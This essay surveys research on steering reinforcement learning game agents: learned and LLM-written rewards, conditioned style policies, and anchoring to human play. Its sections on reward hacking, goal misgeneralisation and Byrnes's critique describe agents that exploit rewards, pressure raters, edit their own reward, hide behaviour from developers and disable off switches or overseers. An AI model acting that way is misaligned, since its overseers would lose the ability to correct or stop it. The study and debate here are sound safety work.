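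In *Motif* (2023), Klissarov, D'Oro, Sodhani and colleagues replaced the human judge with a language model. They used NetHack, a long and difficult dungeon game that describes events in short text messages. Meta's Llama 2 compared pairs of messages and chose the one that looked more promising for a player. The researchers then trained a reward network on these choices, using the same preference model as Christiano and colleagues. An agent trained only on this learned reward scored higher in the game than one trained on the score itself.

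Because the judge took its criteria from a written prompt, the researchers could steer the agent by rewriting the prompt, though each new prompt required another round of training. They trained one agent to collect gold, one to descend quickly and one to fight monsters. This is close to the upper level of Silver and Sutton's scheme, with a written prompt in place of the user's ratings.

Klissarov, Henaff, Raileanu and colleagues reduced the need for retraining in *MaestroMotif*, presented at a 2025 conference. A designer describes a handful of skills in words, and each skill gets its own reward, based on the language model's preferences. Once the agent has learned the skills, a language model writes a short program that switches between them, so the agent can take on a new task without further training. A request therefore only selects among skills the agent has already learned from those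 rewards.

A language model can also write the reward as program code. In *Eureka* (2023), Ma, Liang, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 do this for 29 simulated robot tasks. It wrote several versions, received statistics on how training had gone under each, and revised the best one. Its rewards beat those written by human experts on 83% of the tasks. The procedure still needs some measure of success to identify the best version, so people must still state what they want through that measure.

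### When the reward is wrong

*Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (Clark and Amodei, OpenAI, 2016) describes an agent that played the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, and the developers assumed that a high score would go with a good race. The agent never finished the race. It circled in a lagoon, knocking over three targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the course, but it scored on average 20% more than human players.

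This is a clear case of reward hacking, and it was easy to notice and fix. The developers could add rewards for passing waypoints or remove the targets from the lagoon. Under a two-level scheme, a user who saw the burning boat would rate it poorly, and the upper level would reduce the weight on targets.

*Motif* reports a subtler case from NetHack, in which the agent had to reach a character called the Oracle. The program checked for success by looking at the symbols next to the agent on the screen. When the researchers combined this reward with the one from the language model, the agent learned to eat something that causes hallucinations. Nearby monsters then looked like other characters, including the Oracle, so the check succeeded and the success rate alone would not have revealed the problem. The researchers attributed it to combining two rewards that had each seemed harmless on its own.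 This matters for Silver and Sutton's proposal because their reward network is meant to combine signals freely.

### When the reward is right and the goal is wrong

An agent can also go wrong when the reward is exactly what its designer intended. *Goal misgeneralisation* means learning a goal that matches the intended one in training but differs from it in new situations. Langosco, Koch, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using the platform game CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of a level, must get past pits and monsters, and is rewarded only for touching a coin.

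The researchers trained agents on 100,000 automatically generated levels, with the coin always at the far right. When they moved the coin, the agents still avoided the hazards skilfully but often ran past it to the end of the level. Getting the coin and going to the right-hand end had earned the same reward in every training level, so nothing in training favoured getting the coin. In another game, agents learned to open chests with keys in levels where keys were scarce. When the researchers made keys plentiful, the agents kept collecting keys they had no use for.

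User feedback would not have helped here. Anyone watching the training games would have seen the agent reach the coin and been satisfied every time, so the upper level would have had nothing to correct. More varied training did help. The agents missed the coin less often when the researchers placed it randomly in some training levels, and the improvement grew with the share of such levels.

An agent could mislearn an order in the same way. Suppose that in every training game the enemy stands to the right of the agent's unit. A bonus for retreating when told to would reward "move left" just as much as "move away from the enemy". If the agent learned "move left", it would respond to "retreat" by moving its unit toward any enemy on the left.

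### Byrnes's reply

The fullest criticism of the proposal is by Steven Byrnes, who works on how to give reinforcement learning agents acceptable motives. Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, agrees with Silver and Sutton that the most powerful future systems will probably be reinforcement learning agents, but disagrees that their plan would make such agents steerable. His argument concerns agents far more capable than any game program, but most of its premises also apply to games.

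Byrnes first argues that a sufficiently capable agent can exploit any reward of the proposed kind. If the reward counts steps on a fitness tracker, the agent can attach the tracker to a paint shaker. If it depends on a Spanish exam in five years, the agent can gather money and bribe the examiner. Adding human feedback does not solve the problem, because the agent can pressure people into giving good ratings. In a DeepMind podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver suggested that an agent that responded to signs of human distress would stop making paperclips in time. Byrnes answers that an agent rewarded for reducing signs of distress may find it easier to suppress the signs than to relieve the distress.

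He imagines a two-level system with a hundred measurements, each with an adjustable weight, and a user who sets the weights by pressing a "good" or "bad" button. The upper level can only choose among the rewards that these measurements allow, a set he calls "a 100-dimensional snake pit". If all of those rewards lead a capable agent to dangerous behaviour, a clever way of choosing among them does not help.

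Even a good reward might not produce the intended goal. The agents Byrnes has in mind use their value function to judge a plan before any reward arrives. The value function approximates the reward in familiar situations but can differ from it in new ones. He gives the example that many people refuse to try an addictive drug, although it would be highly rewarding, because the plan seems bad to them in advance. Some alcoholics take medicine that makes drinking unpleasant, which amounts to editing their own reward. Byrnes thinks the people who avoid the drug are right to do so, but a developer would have reason to worry about an agent that altered its reward to suit its present goals.

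Another premise is Byrnes's claim that most people care about others and want to follow norms because something in the human brain rewards them for it, and that language models pick up similar behaviour by imitating human text. An agent that learns only from its own experience has neither that reward nor human text to imitate. It can learn what people want, as a hunter learns what an animal wants, without coming to want it too. It will therefore cooperate only while doing so increases its reward.

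Byrnes accepts that developers already do impressive things with reinforcement learning. They train an agent, watch what it does, change the reward or the environment if they dislike it, and train again. He calls this "the usual agent debugging loop" and expects it to keep working for some time. He argues that the loop fails once an agent plans well enough to treat its developers' corrections as another obstacle. Such an agent would hide what it was doing until nobody could switch it off. The loop might also remove the warning signs, since developers would train away each visible failure and conclude that they had solved the problem.

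In a follow-up, *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes adds that he expects failures like these to return because developers write reward functions in code, not in natural language. *Motif* weakens this point somewhat, because a sentence did determine the reward in that work. But the sentence took effect through a trained network, and the agent still learned to exploit whatever the resulting reward measured.

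He thinks the problem can be solved. Some people are both capable and kind, which suggests to him that a suitable reward exists. He considers rewarding only short-term results, so that the agent has no use for elaborate schemes, but rejects this as too limiting because long-term planning is much of what makes these agents attractive. A game agent would be limited in the same way. If it looked only a turn ahead, it could not prepare a trap or sacrifice a piece for a later advantage.

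### The answers he received

In a comment on Byrnes's essay, one reader said that reward hacking may make it harder to build capable agents, as well as safe ones. The reader suggested that AlphaZero became so strong partly because it is easy to make a game whose reward cannot be hacked. On messier tasks, the reader argued, agents that learn to produce impressive but useless results would have little value, so developers would have to solve reward hacking before they could build dangerous agents.

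Byrnes replied with the example of a reward button. A person tells the agent to earn a billion dollars and presses the button only when the money is in the bank. The agent cannot gain by faking success, and the developer does not need to have solved any deep problem. This works until the agent can seize the button. Byrnes did not think the button could produce trustworthy research on AI safety, because wrong arguments can persuade the people who judge such research. His critic thought that checking a solution is usually much easier than finding one, and they did not resolve the disagreement.

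Checking is even easier in a game, because the rules determine who won and a recording shows whether the unit retreated when told to. The critic's point is therefore strong for orders such as "retreat" or "take the left lane", but weaker for "let the beginner have some fun", where the agent could earn good ratings by losing on purpose without the beginner noticing.

Another reader thought that Byrnes had given too much weight to reward hacking and too little to goal misgeneralisation. The reader argued that an agent cannot yet force anyone to give it good ratings while its values are forming, so it might never learn to want to. Byrnes replied that AlphaZero learns early in its chess training that losing the queen is bad, but still discovers queen sacrifices because it keeps exploring. He expects a powerful agent to find profitable hacks in the same way.

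He also argued that goal misgeneralisation usually corrects itself in an agent that keeps learning. The update rule given earlier for the strip game shows why. Suppose an agent estimates that running to the end of a CoinRun level is worth 1, but the coin has been moved and the run is now worth 0. With a learning rate of 0.1, ten runs lower the estimate to about 0.35. The exceptions are actions that the agent can take only once, such as disabling its off switch, and situations that it deliberately avoids, since it never finds out that it was wrong about them.

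Another reply made on Silver's behalf was that developers will have time to experiment before agents can do irreparable harm. Byrnes objected that nobody can know this problem is solvable until someone solves it. Another reader expected patches to work in every case developers test but to fail once agents reach some higher level of ability, and thought the important question was where that level lies.

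### Which premises games can test

Evidence from games supports the premise about reward hacking. The CoastRunners boat and the hallucinating NetHack player both exploited a reward that had looked sensible, and neither needed anything like the foresight that Byrnes attributes to future agents.

The snake-pit premise is false for simple requests in a closed game. When a game has a few well-understood signals, developers can try many weights and see whether any gives the behaviour they want. In the strip game, any w₂ between 2/3 and 1 makes the unit retreat, and the once-per-game limit stops it from farming the bonus. The Enduro car shows that people can also find a workable reward in a real video game. Byrnes needs the premise only for agents that act in the open world, where there are far more ways to change a measurement without doing what it was meant to measure.

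The CoinRun results support his claim that an agent's goals can differ from its reward in new situations. Researchers could test his claim about self-correction in the same game by moving the coin and letting a trained agent continue to learn. The experiments with randomly placed coins suggest that the agent would recover, though the agents in those experiments trained on varied levels from the start.

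Games say much less about kindness. OpenAI Five's bots supported their human teammates, but helping was also the way to score.

The premise about planning around correction is the hardest to test. AlphaZero's inputs describe a chessboard and contain no information about developers or the possibility that they might retrain it. An experimenter could give the strip game a simple overseer that calls off half of all attacks and declares a draw, which would reduce the value of an attack from 2/3 to 1/3. If the unit could reach a switch and turn the overseer off before the fighting starts, an attack would be worth 2/3 again, so training would favour using the switch. But this agent would learn about the switch by trial and error over many games, whereas Byrnes's premise concerns an agent that works out, before its first attempt, that people may try to stop it.

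## The view that the agent must be trained to take a control signal

A person who wants to change a unit's behaviour during play cannot wait for developers to retrain it with a new reward. On this view, the agent has to practise responding to requests while it is learning the game. Developers therefore vary the request from one training game to the next and make the reward depend on that request.

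### One policy for many rewards

A common way to do this is to split the reward in two:

r(s, a; θ) = r_task(s, a) + Σ θᵢ rᵢ(s, a)

The first term rewards playing the game well and stays the same throughout training. Each rᵢ rewards one kind of behaviour, such as retreating or using a certain weapon, and the style parameter θᵢ sets how strongly. (Here θ is the list of style parameters, although the AlphaGo Zero loss used the same letter for the network's weights.) The training program draws a new θ for each game, and the network receives it along with the observation at every step. This makes the policy a conditioned one, π(a|s, θ). Because the reward depends on θ, training pushes the network to respond to it.

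In the strip game, the once-per-game bonus for retreating from an adjacent enemy, θ, can be drawn at random between 0 and 1. Attacking a flawless opponent is still worth 2/3, so a fully trained unit attacks when θ is below 2/3 and retreats when it is higher. A person can raise θ above 2/3 on turn 12 and see the unit retreat on turn 13.

The same arithmetic applies in larger games. Suppose that following a request lowers the probability of winning by 0.15 and raises a style score, which runs from 0 to 1, by 0.9. If a win counts +1 and a loss −1, every win that becomes a loss costs 2, so the style costs 0.30 per game. Following the request pays when

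0.9θ > 0.30, or θ > 1/3

At θ = 0.2, the agent would gain 0.18 and lose 0.30 by complying, so it does better to ignore the request. At θ = 0.5, it would gain 0.45, so it does better to comply. If a lost game counted as 0 instead of −1, the threshold for complying would fall from 1/3 to 1/6, and the agent would do better to comply at θ = 0.2 too. Whether a given weight is enough to make the agent comply therefore depends on the scale of the task reward.

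An agent can also comply in part, for example by using the requested weapon until its health runs low. Whatever its options, raising θ never makes a perfectly trained agent show less of the style. Let policy A be the best at weight θ and policy B the best at a larger weight θ′, and write T for a policy's expected task reward and S for its expected style score. Then

T_A + θS_A ≥ T_B + θS_B

T_B + θ′S_B ≥ T_A + θ′S_A

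Adding the two lines and cancelling gives (θ′ − θ)(S_B − S_A) ≥ 0, so S_B is at least as large as S_A. If θ is not negative, the first line then implies that T_B is no larger than T_A. Raising the weight therefore either produces more style and worse task performance, or changes nothing. The change need not be gradual, and in the strip game it all happens at a weight of 2/3.

### From goals to strategies

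Researchers first used this design to give one agent many goals. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020) traces the idea to work by Kaelbling in 1993. A 2011 system called Horde learned a separate value function for each goal from a shared stream of experience. *Universal Value Function Approximators* (Schaul, Horgan and colleagues, 2015) replaced these separate functions with a single network, V(s, g), which estimates the future reward from position s when the goal is g. One version converts the position and the goal into separate lists of numbers and takes their dot product as the value. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017) describes the usual training routine, in which the program picks a goal at the start of each attempt and gives the policy that same goal at every step.

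A single network can apply what it learned about one goal to another. Schaul and colleagues trained one on a maze of four rooms, using only goals in the first three. The values it produced for goals in the fourth room were good enough to guide an agent there. Horde could not have done this, because it would have no value function for a goal it had not been trained on.

AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II agent, used the same design for whole strategies. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, describes a policy π(a|s, z), where z summarises a human player's strategy in one game. The summary lists the first 20 buildings and units the player made, and records which units, buildings and upgrades appeared at any point in the game. The team extracted these summaries from 971,000 recorded games. During reinforcement learning,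 the agent sometimes received a summary and earned extra reward for following it. For the opening, this reward depended on the edit distance between the agent's build order and the human player's, which is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other. Each type of extra reward was active with a probability of 25%.

The purpose was to help the agent explore. An agent that has learned to fight with ground units will do worse at first if it builds aircraft, because it can't yet use them well. It may therefore never learn that aircraft can win. A reward for copying a human who built aircraft keeps the agent building them until it learns to use them. In a smaller experiment, adding z raised the agent's Elo rating from 1,400 to 1,540.

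AlphaStar could therefore take a kind of order, but the versions that reached Grandmaster level on the public ladder played without z and chose their own strategies. Vinyals and colleagues also trained 17 other agents with z fixed to hand-picked strategies, such as an early rush or early flying units, and used them as test opponents. These agents suggest that z can direct play, but each trained with only one fixed strategy, so they do not show that a person can switch one agent between strategies.

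### Training a fighter with twenty styles

Capobianco, van Seijen and colleagues at Sony (2026) tried to provide that kind of control in *Coachable Agents for Interactive Gameplay*, training agents for two commercial games and a simulated walking figure. Most of their experiments use Horizon Forbidden West, an adventure game in which the heroine, Aloy, fights animal-like robots. She has a spear, traps and six other weapons, and some of her ammunition can burn, freeze or stun the robots. The agent reads data from the game engine and presses the buttons of a virtual PlayStation controller five times a second.

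The task reward gives Aloy 0.03 for each point of damage to the enemy and deducts 500 if she dies, with a few smaller penalties. The researchers added rewards for 18 styles: fighting hand to hand (melee), using traps, using each of the six weapons, exploiting each of seven elemental effects, and removing each of three kinds of machine part. Two more settings bring the total to 20. One is the default, with every weight at zero, and the other uses a negative weight to discourage a powerful weapon called the Skykiller.

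The largest weight varies widely between styles. It is 0.3 for the Skykiller and 30 for the Icestorm Boltblaster, another weapon. With no request, the agent did about 1,917 points of damage per battle with the Skykiller and 3 with the Boltblaster. A small bonus is enough to encourage something the agent already does, but it probably needs a much larger one to use a weapon it normally leaves alone.

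The choice of practice requests also mattered because many of the styles conflict. For example, Aloy cannot do all her damage with two different weapons. In 87% of training games, the program therefore picked one style, drew its weight at random from the allowed range, and set the other 17 weights to zero. In 10% it drew all 18 weights independently, and in 3% it set them all to zero.

The researchers also reused each game by relabelling it, a technique they call *task impersonation*. Suppose a unit in the strip game retreats while θ is 0.2 and earns a bonus of 0.2. The program can calculate that the same retreat would have earned 0.9 if θ had been 0.9, and train the network on both versions. This is valid because θ affects the reward and the agent's choices but not the rules of the game. It requires a learning method that can use moves chosen by a different policy, as the one used here can.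 In Horizon, the program paired each recorded step with four newly drawn sets of weights as well as the original. A training run took about three days on one graphics processor, with 100 other processes playing the game.

Capobianco and colleagues tested these choices by changing them one at a time against the two hardest enemies. Removing relabelling significantly lowered both the win rate and the style score. Using one extra set of weights was better than using none, but gave a lower win rate than using four. Drawing all 18 weights independently in every game also hurt performance significantly. Surprisingly, the agent did better when it practised a style over a range of weights than when it always practised at the exact weight used in the test, which the researchers attributed to more varied training. A separate method of balancing the stored experience, which had been important in the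 racing game, made almost no difference here.

### How well the agent followed requests

The main test covered every combination of 20 styles, 19 enemies and three locations. Five separately trained agents each played every combination ten times, for a total of 57,000 battles. The researchers set the weight of each requested style to about 95% of its maximum. For most styles, the score is the share of damage Aloy did in the requested way. For the part-removal styles, it is the share of the relevant parts she removed.

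With no request, the agent won 99.8% of its battles. When asked to use a particular weapon, it did at least 98% of its damage with that weapon and won between 88% and 99% of the time. When asked not to use the Skykiller, it used other weapons and still won 97%. The elemental styles scored about 0.84 for acid and fire, but only 0.48 for plasma and 0.41 for shock.

To find out whether learning so many styles had weakened the agent, Capobianco and colleagues trained specialists in five of the harder ones. Each specialist practised a single style.

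| Style | Style score, general agent | Style score, specialist | Win rate, general agent | Win rate, specialist |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Melee | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Traps | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Icestorm Boltblaster | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Shock | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| Removing canisters | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.96 | 0.65 |

For the first three styles, being able to take other requests lowered the agent's win rate by about three points. The canister specialist followed the request less closely and won less often than the general agent. The researchers suggest this is because practice in other styles teaches the general agent useful things about fighting. The shock specialist is harder to judge because it followed the request more closely but won much less often. It may just balance the two differently.

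Most of the lost wins in the melee row come from the style itself. The general agent wins almost every battle when left alone. When told to fight hand to hand, it reaches a style score of 0.90 but wins 83% of battles, a drop of about 17 points. The agent is following a command, because it gives up wins when a person changes the input.

A user can also choose a point between these extremes. When the researchers increased the weight in equal steps, the melee win rate fell from nearly 100% to about 40% as the style score rose. The 40% is well below the 83% in the main test, possibly because this curve comes from a harder set of battles. Results did vary widely by enemy. With all the styles pooled, the agent won nearly every battle against most machines but only about 60% against the toughest, the Slaughterspine. These enemies are computer-controlled and do not learn. An opponent that adapted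 to a spear-only Aloy might lower the win rate further.

### Parts, explosives and loose requests

Under the part-removal styles, the agent removed about twice as many parts as it did under other styles. But its reward counted a part as removed whether Aloy had detached it or destroyed it. The agent learned to fire the Skykiller's explosive ammunition, which often blew off several parts at once. The researchers call this strategy crude. It is a mild case of reward hacking, and it would not serve a player who wanted the parts intact.

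As a second side effect, the same reward caused an unusual number of battles against the three weakest machines to run out of time, including 57 of 1,140 against the smallest, the Burrower. Capobianco and colleagues think that removing a part was worth so much more than destroying such a weak enemy that the agent chased it around looking for the perfect shot.

The elemental styles left the agent similar freedom. Their main reward is for damage done with any weapon while the machine is in the state the user requested, such as burning or frozen. The five separately trained agents settled on different combinations of weapons for the same request. In one recorded battle, the agent used one weapon to put the machine in the requested state, then switched to a more powerful one while the state lasted. This suits a user who wants the machine to suffer the effects of fire, but not one who wants to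 see fire arrows.

### Changing the request and the enemy

The style stayed fixed throughout each training game, but a user can change it at any moment. The researchers tested this by switching the requested weapon when the enemy's health fell below half. The agent took an average of 3.5 steps, or 0.7 seconds, to select the new weapon, across all pairs of weapons and all enemies. Its win rate and style score both stayed close to 1.

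They also sent the agent into battles unlike any in its training:

| Enemy | In training? | Style score | Win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thunderjaw | Yes | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Specter Prime | Yes | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Stormbird | No | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Tremortusk | No | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Dreadwing | No | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Two Thunderjaws | No | 0.69 | 0.23 |
| Two Specter Primes | No | 0.74 | 0.33 |

The Dreadwing result is impressive because the Dreadwing flies and none of the 19 training enemies do. Against two enemies at once, the agent usually lost, but its style scores fell only slightly, so it kept using the requested methods even in fights it was losing. It is unclear whether it would have won more of these fights if it had been free to choose its weapons.

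### Racing with less fuel

In the second game, Gran Turismo 7, a driving style can also help the agent win. A car that uses less fuel or wears its tyres more slowly can go longer before a pit stop, but it laps more slowly. Capobianco and colleagues gave their racing agent adjustable penalties for fuel use and tyre wear. The strongest settings delayed the pit stop by as much as 60% and added two to three seconds to each lap. If a stop takes 25 seconds, an agent that loses 2.5 seconds per lap loses that much time in ten laps, which cancels the benefit of skipping a stop. A person who knows the length of the race can decide whether the delay is worthwhile and set the penalties accordingly.

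A weight can also be negative. A negative weight on the tyre penalty rewards the agent for wearing out its tyres, and the car learned to drift, sliding sideways through corners. Another style parameter sets how close the car can come to its rivals without a penalty. With a small margin, the car overtook, won and collided more often, and with a large one it backed away when others approached. This parameter is a distance in the reward formula rather than a weight on a separate bonus, but the network receives it in the same way.

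The experiment with the walking figure checked whether the agent needs to train with requests. Users could ask for one of three arm poses and a step length between 30 and 65 centimetres. After training, the figure held the requested pose and step length in about 95% of cases. A version trained without the style design walked just as successfully, but it never held the requested pose and matched the requested step length only about 5% of the time.

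### A football team that takes sentences

All of these controls are numbers, and most people would rather give orders in words. *Complex Instruction Following with Diverse Style Policies in Football Games* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at the Chinese games company Tencent that accepts sentences. The system, Language-Controlled Diverse Style Policies (LCDSP), plays five-a-side matches in the simulator Google Research Football and controls every player on its team except the goalkeeper.

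The design first trains a conditioned policy to play in many styles, and a separate language module then turns a sentence into the policy's style parameters. This avoids rewarding the agent directly for obeying sentences, which would be hard because no simple rule determines whether a team has played a patient counter-attacking game.

Ten behaviours have parameters: winning, scoring, not conceding, holding the ball, getting possession, passing, the spacing between players, how far forward the team stands, the type of shot, and the type of movement. The first eight take any value from 0 to 1, and the last two are set with on-off switches. Unlike Sony's researchers, Sun and colleagues made even the reward for winning adjustable. The agent trained against the simulator's built-in opponent and then improved through self-play.

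With so many possible settings, the program has to choose which to practise. For each value of a parameter, it measures the policy's *entropy*, which is high when the policy spreads its probability over many actions and low when it strongly favours a few. It then picks the value ωᵢ with probability

P(ωᵢ) ∝ exp(H_max − H(ωᵢ))

where H(ωᵢ) is the average entropy at that value and H_max is the highest average for any value of the same parameter. If three values have entropies of 2, 1.5 and 1, the program practises them 19%, 31% and 51% of the time. The researchers reason that low entropy is a sign that the policy is learning a distinct style, while a setting whose entropy stays high may not correspond to any effective way of playing. The rule therefore spends less time on settings that the policy finds hard to turn into definite behaviour, and some of these could be settings that people want.

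After equal training, the agent that used this rule earned an average return of 3.50 across all styles, compared with 1.81 for one that practised all settings equally often and 1.87 for one that used an earlier sampling method. Its Elo rating was 94 points above the better of these two, which corresponds to winning about 63% of the match points between them. The rule treats each parameter separately, which did much harm in Horizon. It probably does less harm in football because a team can pass often, stay compact and defend deep at once, whereas Aloy cannot deal most of her damage with every weapon.

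Sun and colleagues also measured what each parameter does. They set it to 0 or 1, kept the other numerical parameters at 0.5 and the switches on, and played 1,000 matches against a copy of the agent with random styles. Some of the results were:

| Parameter | Set to 0 | Set to 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not conceding | Wins 22%, concedes 10.9 goals a match | Wins 54%, concedes 1.0 |
| Scoring | Wins 34%, scores 1.4 | Wins 59%, scores 3.6 |
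| Winning | Wins 53% | Wins 57% |
| Standing forward | Wins 28%, scores 1.3, concedes 1.1 | Wins 31%, scores 2.9, concedes 8.5 |
| Spacing | Wins 50%, makes 163 passes | Wins 33%, makes 118 |
| Passing | Wins 50%, makes 131 passes | Wins 47%, makes 150 |

The team follows its settings even when they badly hurt its results. With no penalty for conceding, it mostly stops defending and loses heavily. The parameter for winning has little effect, because a team rewarded for scoring and for not conceding will try to win anyway. Raising the reward for scoring produced more wins than raising the reward for winning.

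Each parameter can also affect the behaviours that others control. Keeping the players close together led to more passes than asking for passes did, because short passes are easier. A person adjusting the parameters by hand would have to discover such effects by experiment. But when the researchers moved four of the parameters from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, the corresponding statistics changed smoothly and almost linearly.

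### From a sentence to ten parameters

The language module, called the Style Interpreter, uses a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, whose weights stay fixed. The model converts the instruction into a list of numbers, from which a further layer produces a first estimate Yᵢ for each style parameter. The model also reads a short description of the behaviour that the parameter controls, and a small network turns this into a scale γᵢ and a shift βᵢ. The final value is

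ωᵢ = γᵢYᵢ + βᵢ

To train the module, the researchers had GPT-4 write about 8,600 instructions for six tactics: positive attack, all-out attack, balanced play, counter-attack, "park the bus" (defending with nearly everyone) and tiki-taka (keeping the ball with many short passes). One instruction for parking the bus begins "Take a no-risk approach, filling the pitch with defensive bodies". Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, assigned style parameters to each instruction, and GPT-4 checked them. Human experts reviewed a tenth of the results, along with any that GPT-4 had sent back.

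On instructions held back from training, the module had a mean error of 0.671, compared with 0.751 to 0.992 for three earlier methods. It took about 0.09 seconds per instruction. A larger language model reduced the error to 0.629 but took about eight times as long. These errors are useful only for comparing the methods, because their scale is unclear. The parameters run from 0 to 1, so a module that always answered 0.5 would never be wrong by more than 0.5 on any of them. The published figures must therefore use some other scale or add up several errors. The correct answers also came from a language model, and the test sentences described the same six tactics as the training sentences. The test therefore measures how well the module recognises new wordings of familiar tactics, not how well it handles new tactics.

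The matches are better evidence that the whole system works. Sun and colleagues tried 30 instructions for each tactic and played ten matches with each. Tiki-taka produced the most possession and passes. Parking the bus kept the players close together and led to a very high proportion of draws. All-out attack brought more goals and shots than balanced play, but fewer wins than positive attack because the team conceded often.

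The researchers also had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 choose the parameters in place of their module. The results were broadly similar, so the policy does not depend on one translator. Their module matched the requested styles more closely than the general language models but won less often than most of them. The same trade-off appeared in Horizon.

### Requests that nobody built a reward for

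The main objection to this approach is that people can ask only for what the designers built a reward for. Sony's agent can prefer traps because someone wrote a reward for them, but it has no parameter for protecting a bystander or making the fight look close. AlphaStar's designers likewise had to know StarCraft well to decide what z should contain.

A language module can hide this limit without removing it. Suppose a coach tells the football team to attack down the left wing. None of the ten parameters distinguishes left from right, but the module still has to produce ten numbers, and it will probably output those for an ordinary attack. The team would then seem to obey, but the instruction to use the left wing would have no effect.

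Defenders can reply that the parameters work in combinations that nobody trained or planned. Capobianco and colleagues asked the Horizon agent for a weapon or trap together with an elemental effect, such as the Boltblaster with frost. Some training games had all 18 weights active at once, but the chance of drawing a pair with the other 16 weights near zero was about one in ten thousand trillion. The equipment allows 16 pairs. The requested weapon or trap did the most damage in 15 of them, and the requested element did the most in 12. Otherwise, each came second. The only weapon that missed first place was the Skykiller, when requested with fire. The agent did 1,049 points of damage with it and 1,100 with a bow. The agent won between 88% and 98% of its battles, depending on the pair.

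The football example supports the reply in a different way. Nobody wrote a reward specifically for tiki-taka, which is one setting of ten general parameters. The objection is therefore too strong if it means that every request needs its own reward. The designers' measurements limit what people can ask for, but a few measurements can describe many ways of playing.

None of these results shows an agent carrying out a request that its measurements cannot express. The maze network of Schaul and colleagues could handle goals in the fourth room because it received goals in the same form as positions, and it had already learned about positions in that room. Borsa, Barreto and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Successor Features Approximators*, note that this kind of generalisation depends on the network's ability to interpolate between the task descriptions it receives. Capobianco and colleagues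 similarly warn that their own agents may learn one setting well and another badly, and are reliable only within the range of settings they trained on.

An agent could learn what its behaviour leads to before anyone decides what to reward. With *successor features*, which Borsa and colleagues combine with universal value functions, the agent estimates how much of each quantity on a fixed list a policy will accumulate. If a policy will produce 0.5 of the first quantity and 0.8 of the second, its value under weights of 1 and 0.3 is 0.5 + 0.24 = 0.74, and the agent can recalculate this for new weights without playing again. Sony AI (2025) describes a related method, the Proto Successor Measure, as letting agents solve entirely new tasks without retraining. Someone must still express the new task as a reward, but can do so after training.

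Until such methods work in games as complex as Horizon, developers will have to do more work to support requests they didn't foresee. That work is manageable in games because the program already records where all the characters are and what they do. To let players ask Aloy to keep her distance, a developer would need to write a reward based on her distance to the enemy, add another style parameter, and run the three-day training again.

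## The view that the agent should be kept close to human play

A style parameter can express only what its designers thought to measure. Some researchers start instead from the many ways of playing that people already share and mostly have words for. They penalise the agent for departing from an *anchor policy*, a reference policy usually learned from records of human games. On this view, an agent that plays roughly as people do is easier to direct, because people can predict its behaviour and their requests refer to things it already does.

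### Conventions that only the agent shares

Hu and Sadigh (2023), in *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination*, use a small game to show what can go wrong when nothing keeps an agent close to human play. Five balls lie in front of Alice and Bob, some worth +1 and the rest −1. Only Alice can see the values. On each turn she says a number from 1 to 5, and Bob either takes a ball or ends the game. Any ball he takes goes back on the table, now worth −1.

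Alice and Bob can score equally well with any of the 120 ways to pair five numbers with five balls, as long as both have learned the same code. Bob could take ball 3 whenever Alice says "1", for example, although most people would expect him to take the ball she names and to stop when she repeats a number. When Hu and Sadigh trained pairs of agents by ordinary reinforcement learning, separate runs produced different codes. Each pair played perfectly, but a person taking Alice's place would have had to work out the code first.

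This problem hardly arises in Go. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) explains that when two players have opposed interests, self-play can in principle find a strategy that no opponent can beat on average. Self-play has no such guarantee in games that involve cooperation, even with unlimited computing power. For example, an agent that learned a negotiation game from scratch would almost certainly not end up speaking English. The paper treats Dota 2 as an exception because teammates share all their information. OpenAI Five's heroes therefore had no need for a private code, which may be part of why people found them such good teammates.

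Agents that develop a private code can play much worse with an unfamiliar partner. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) cites results from Overcooked V2, a cooking game for two. On one kitchen layout, self-play agents scored 145 with the partner they had trained with and −81 with a partner from another run of the same training program.

Instructions also depend on conventions. The order "retreat" works only if the person and the agent associate it with the same behaviour.

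### The anchored policy

The usual way to keep an agent near an anchor is to subtract a penalty from the reward. Let τ(a) be the probability that the anchor policy plays move a, and Q(a) the move's expected reward. The agent looks for the probabilities π(a) that maximise

Σ π(a)Q(a) − λ Σ π(a) log(π(a)/τ(a))

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of π from τ. It is zero when the two policies are the same and grows as π gives more probability to moves that τ rarely plays. λ sets the size of the penalty for this difference.

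To find the maximum, add a multiplier μ for the condition that the probabilities sum to 1, and set the derivative with respect to each π(a) to zero:

Q(a) − λ[log(π(a)/τ(a)) + 1] − μ = 0

Solving for π(a) and collecting everything that is the same for all moves into one constant gives

π(a) ∝ τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ)

So the agent starts from the human probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows with the value of the move. Suppose people play the first of two moves 80% of the time, although the second is worth one point more, so that τ = (0.8, 0.2) and Q = (0, 1):

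| λ | Weight of first move | Weight of second move | Probability of second move |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.2 · e^0.2 = 0.24 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 · e^1 = 0.54 | 0.40 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 · e^5 = 29.7 | 0.97 |

With a large λ the agent copies people, mistakes included. With a small one it nearly always plays the better move.

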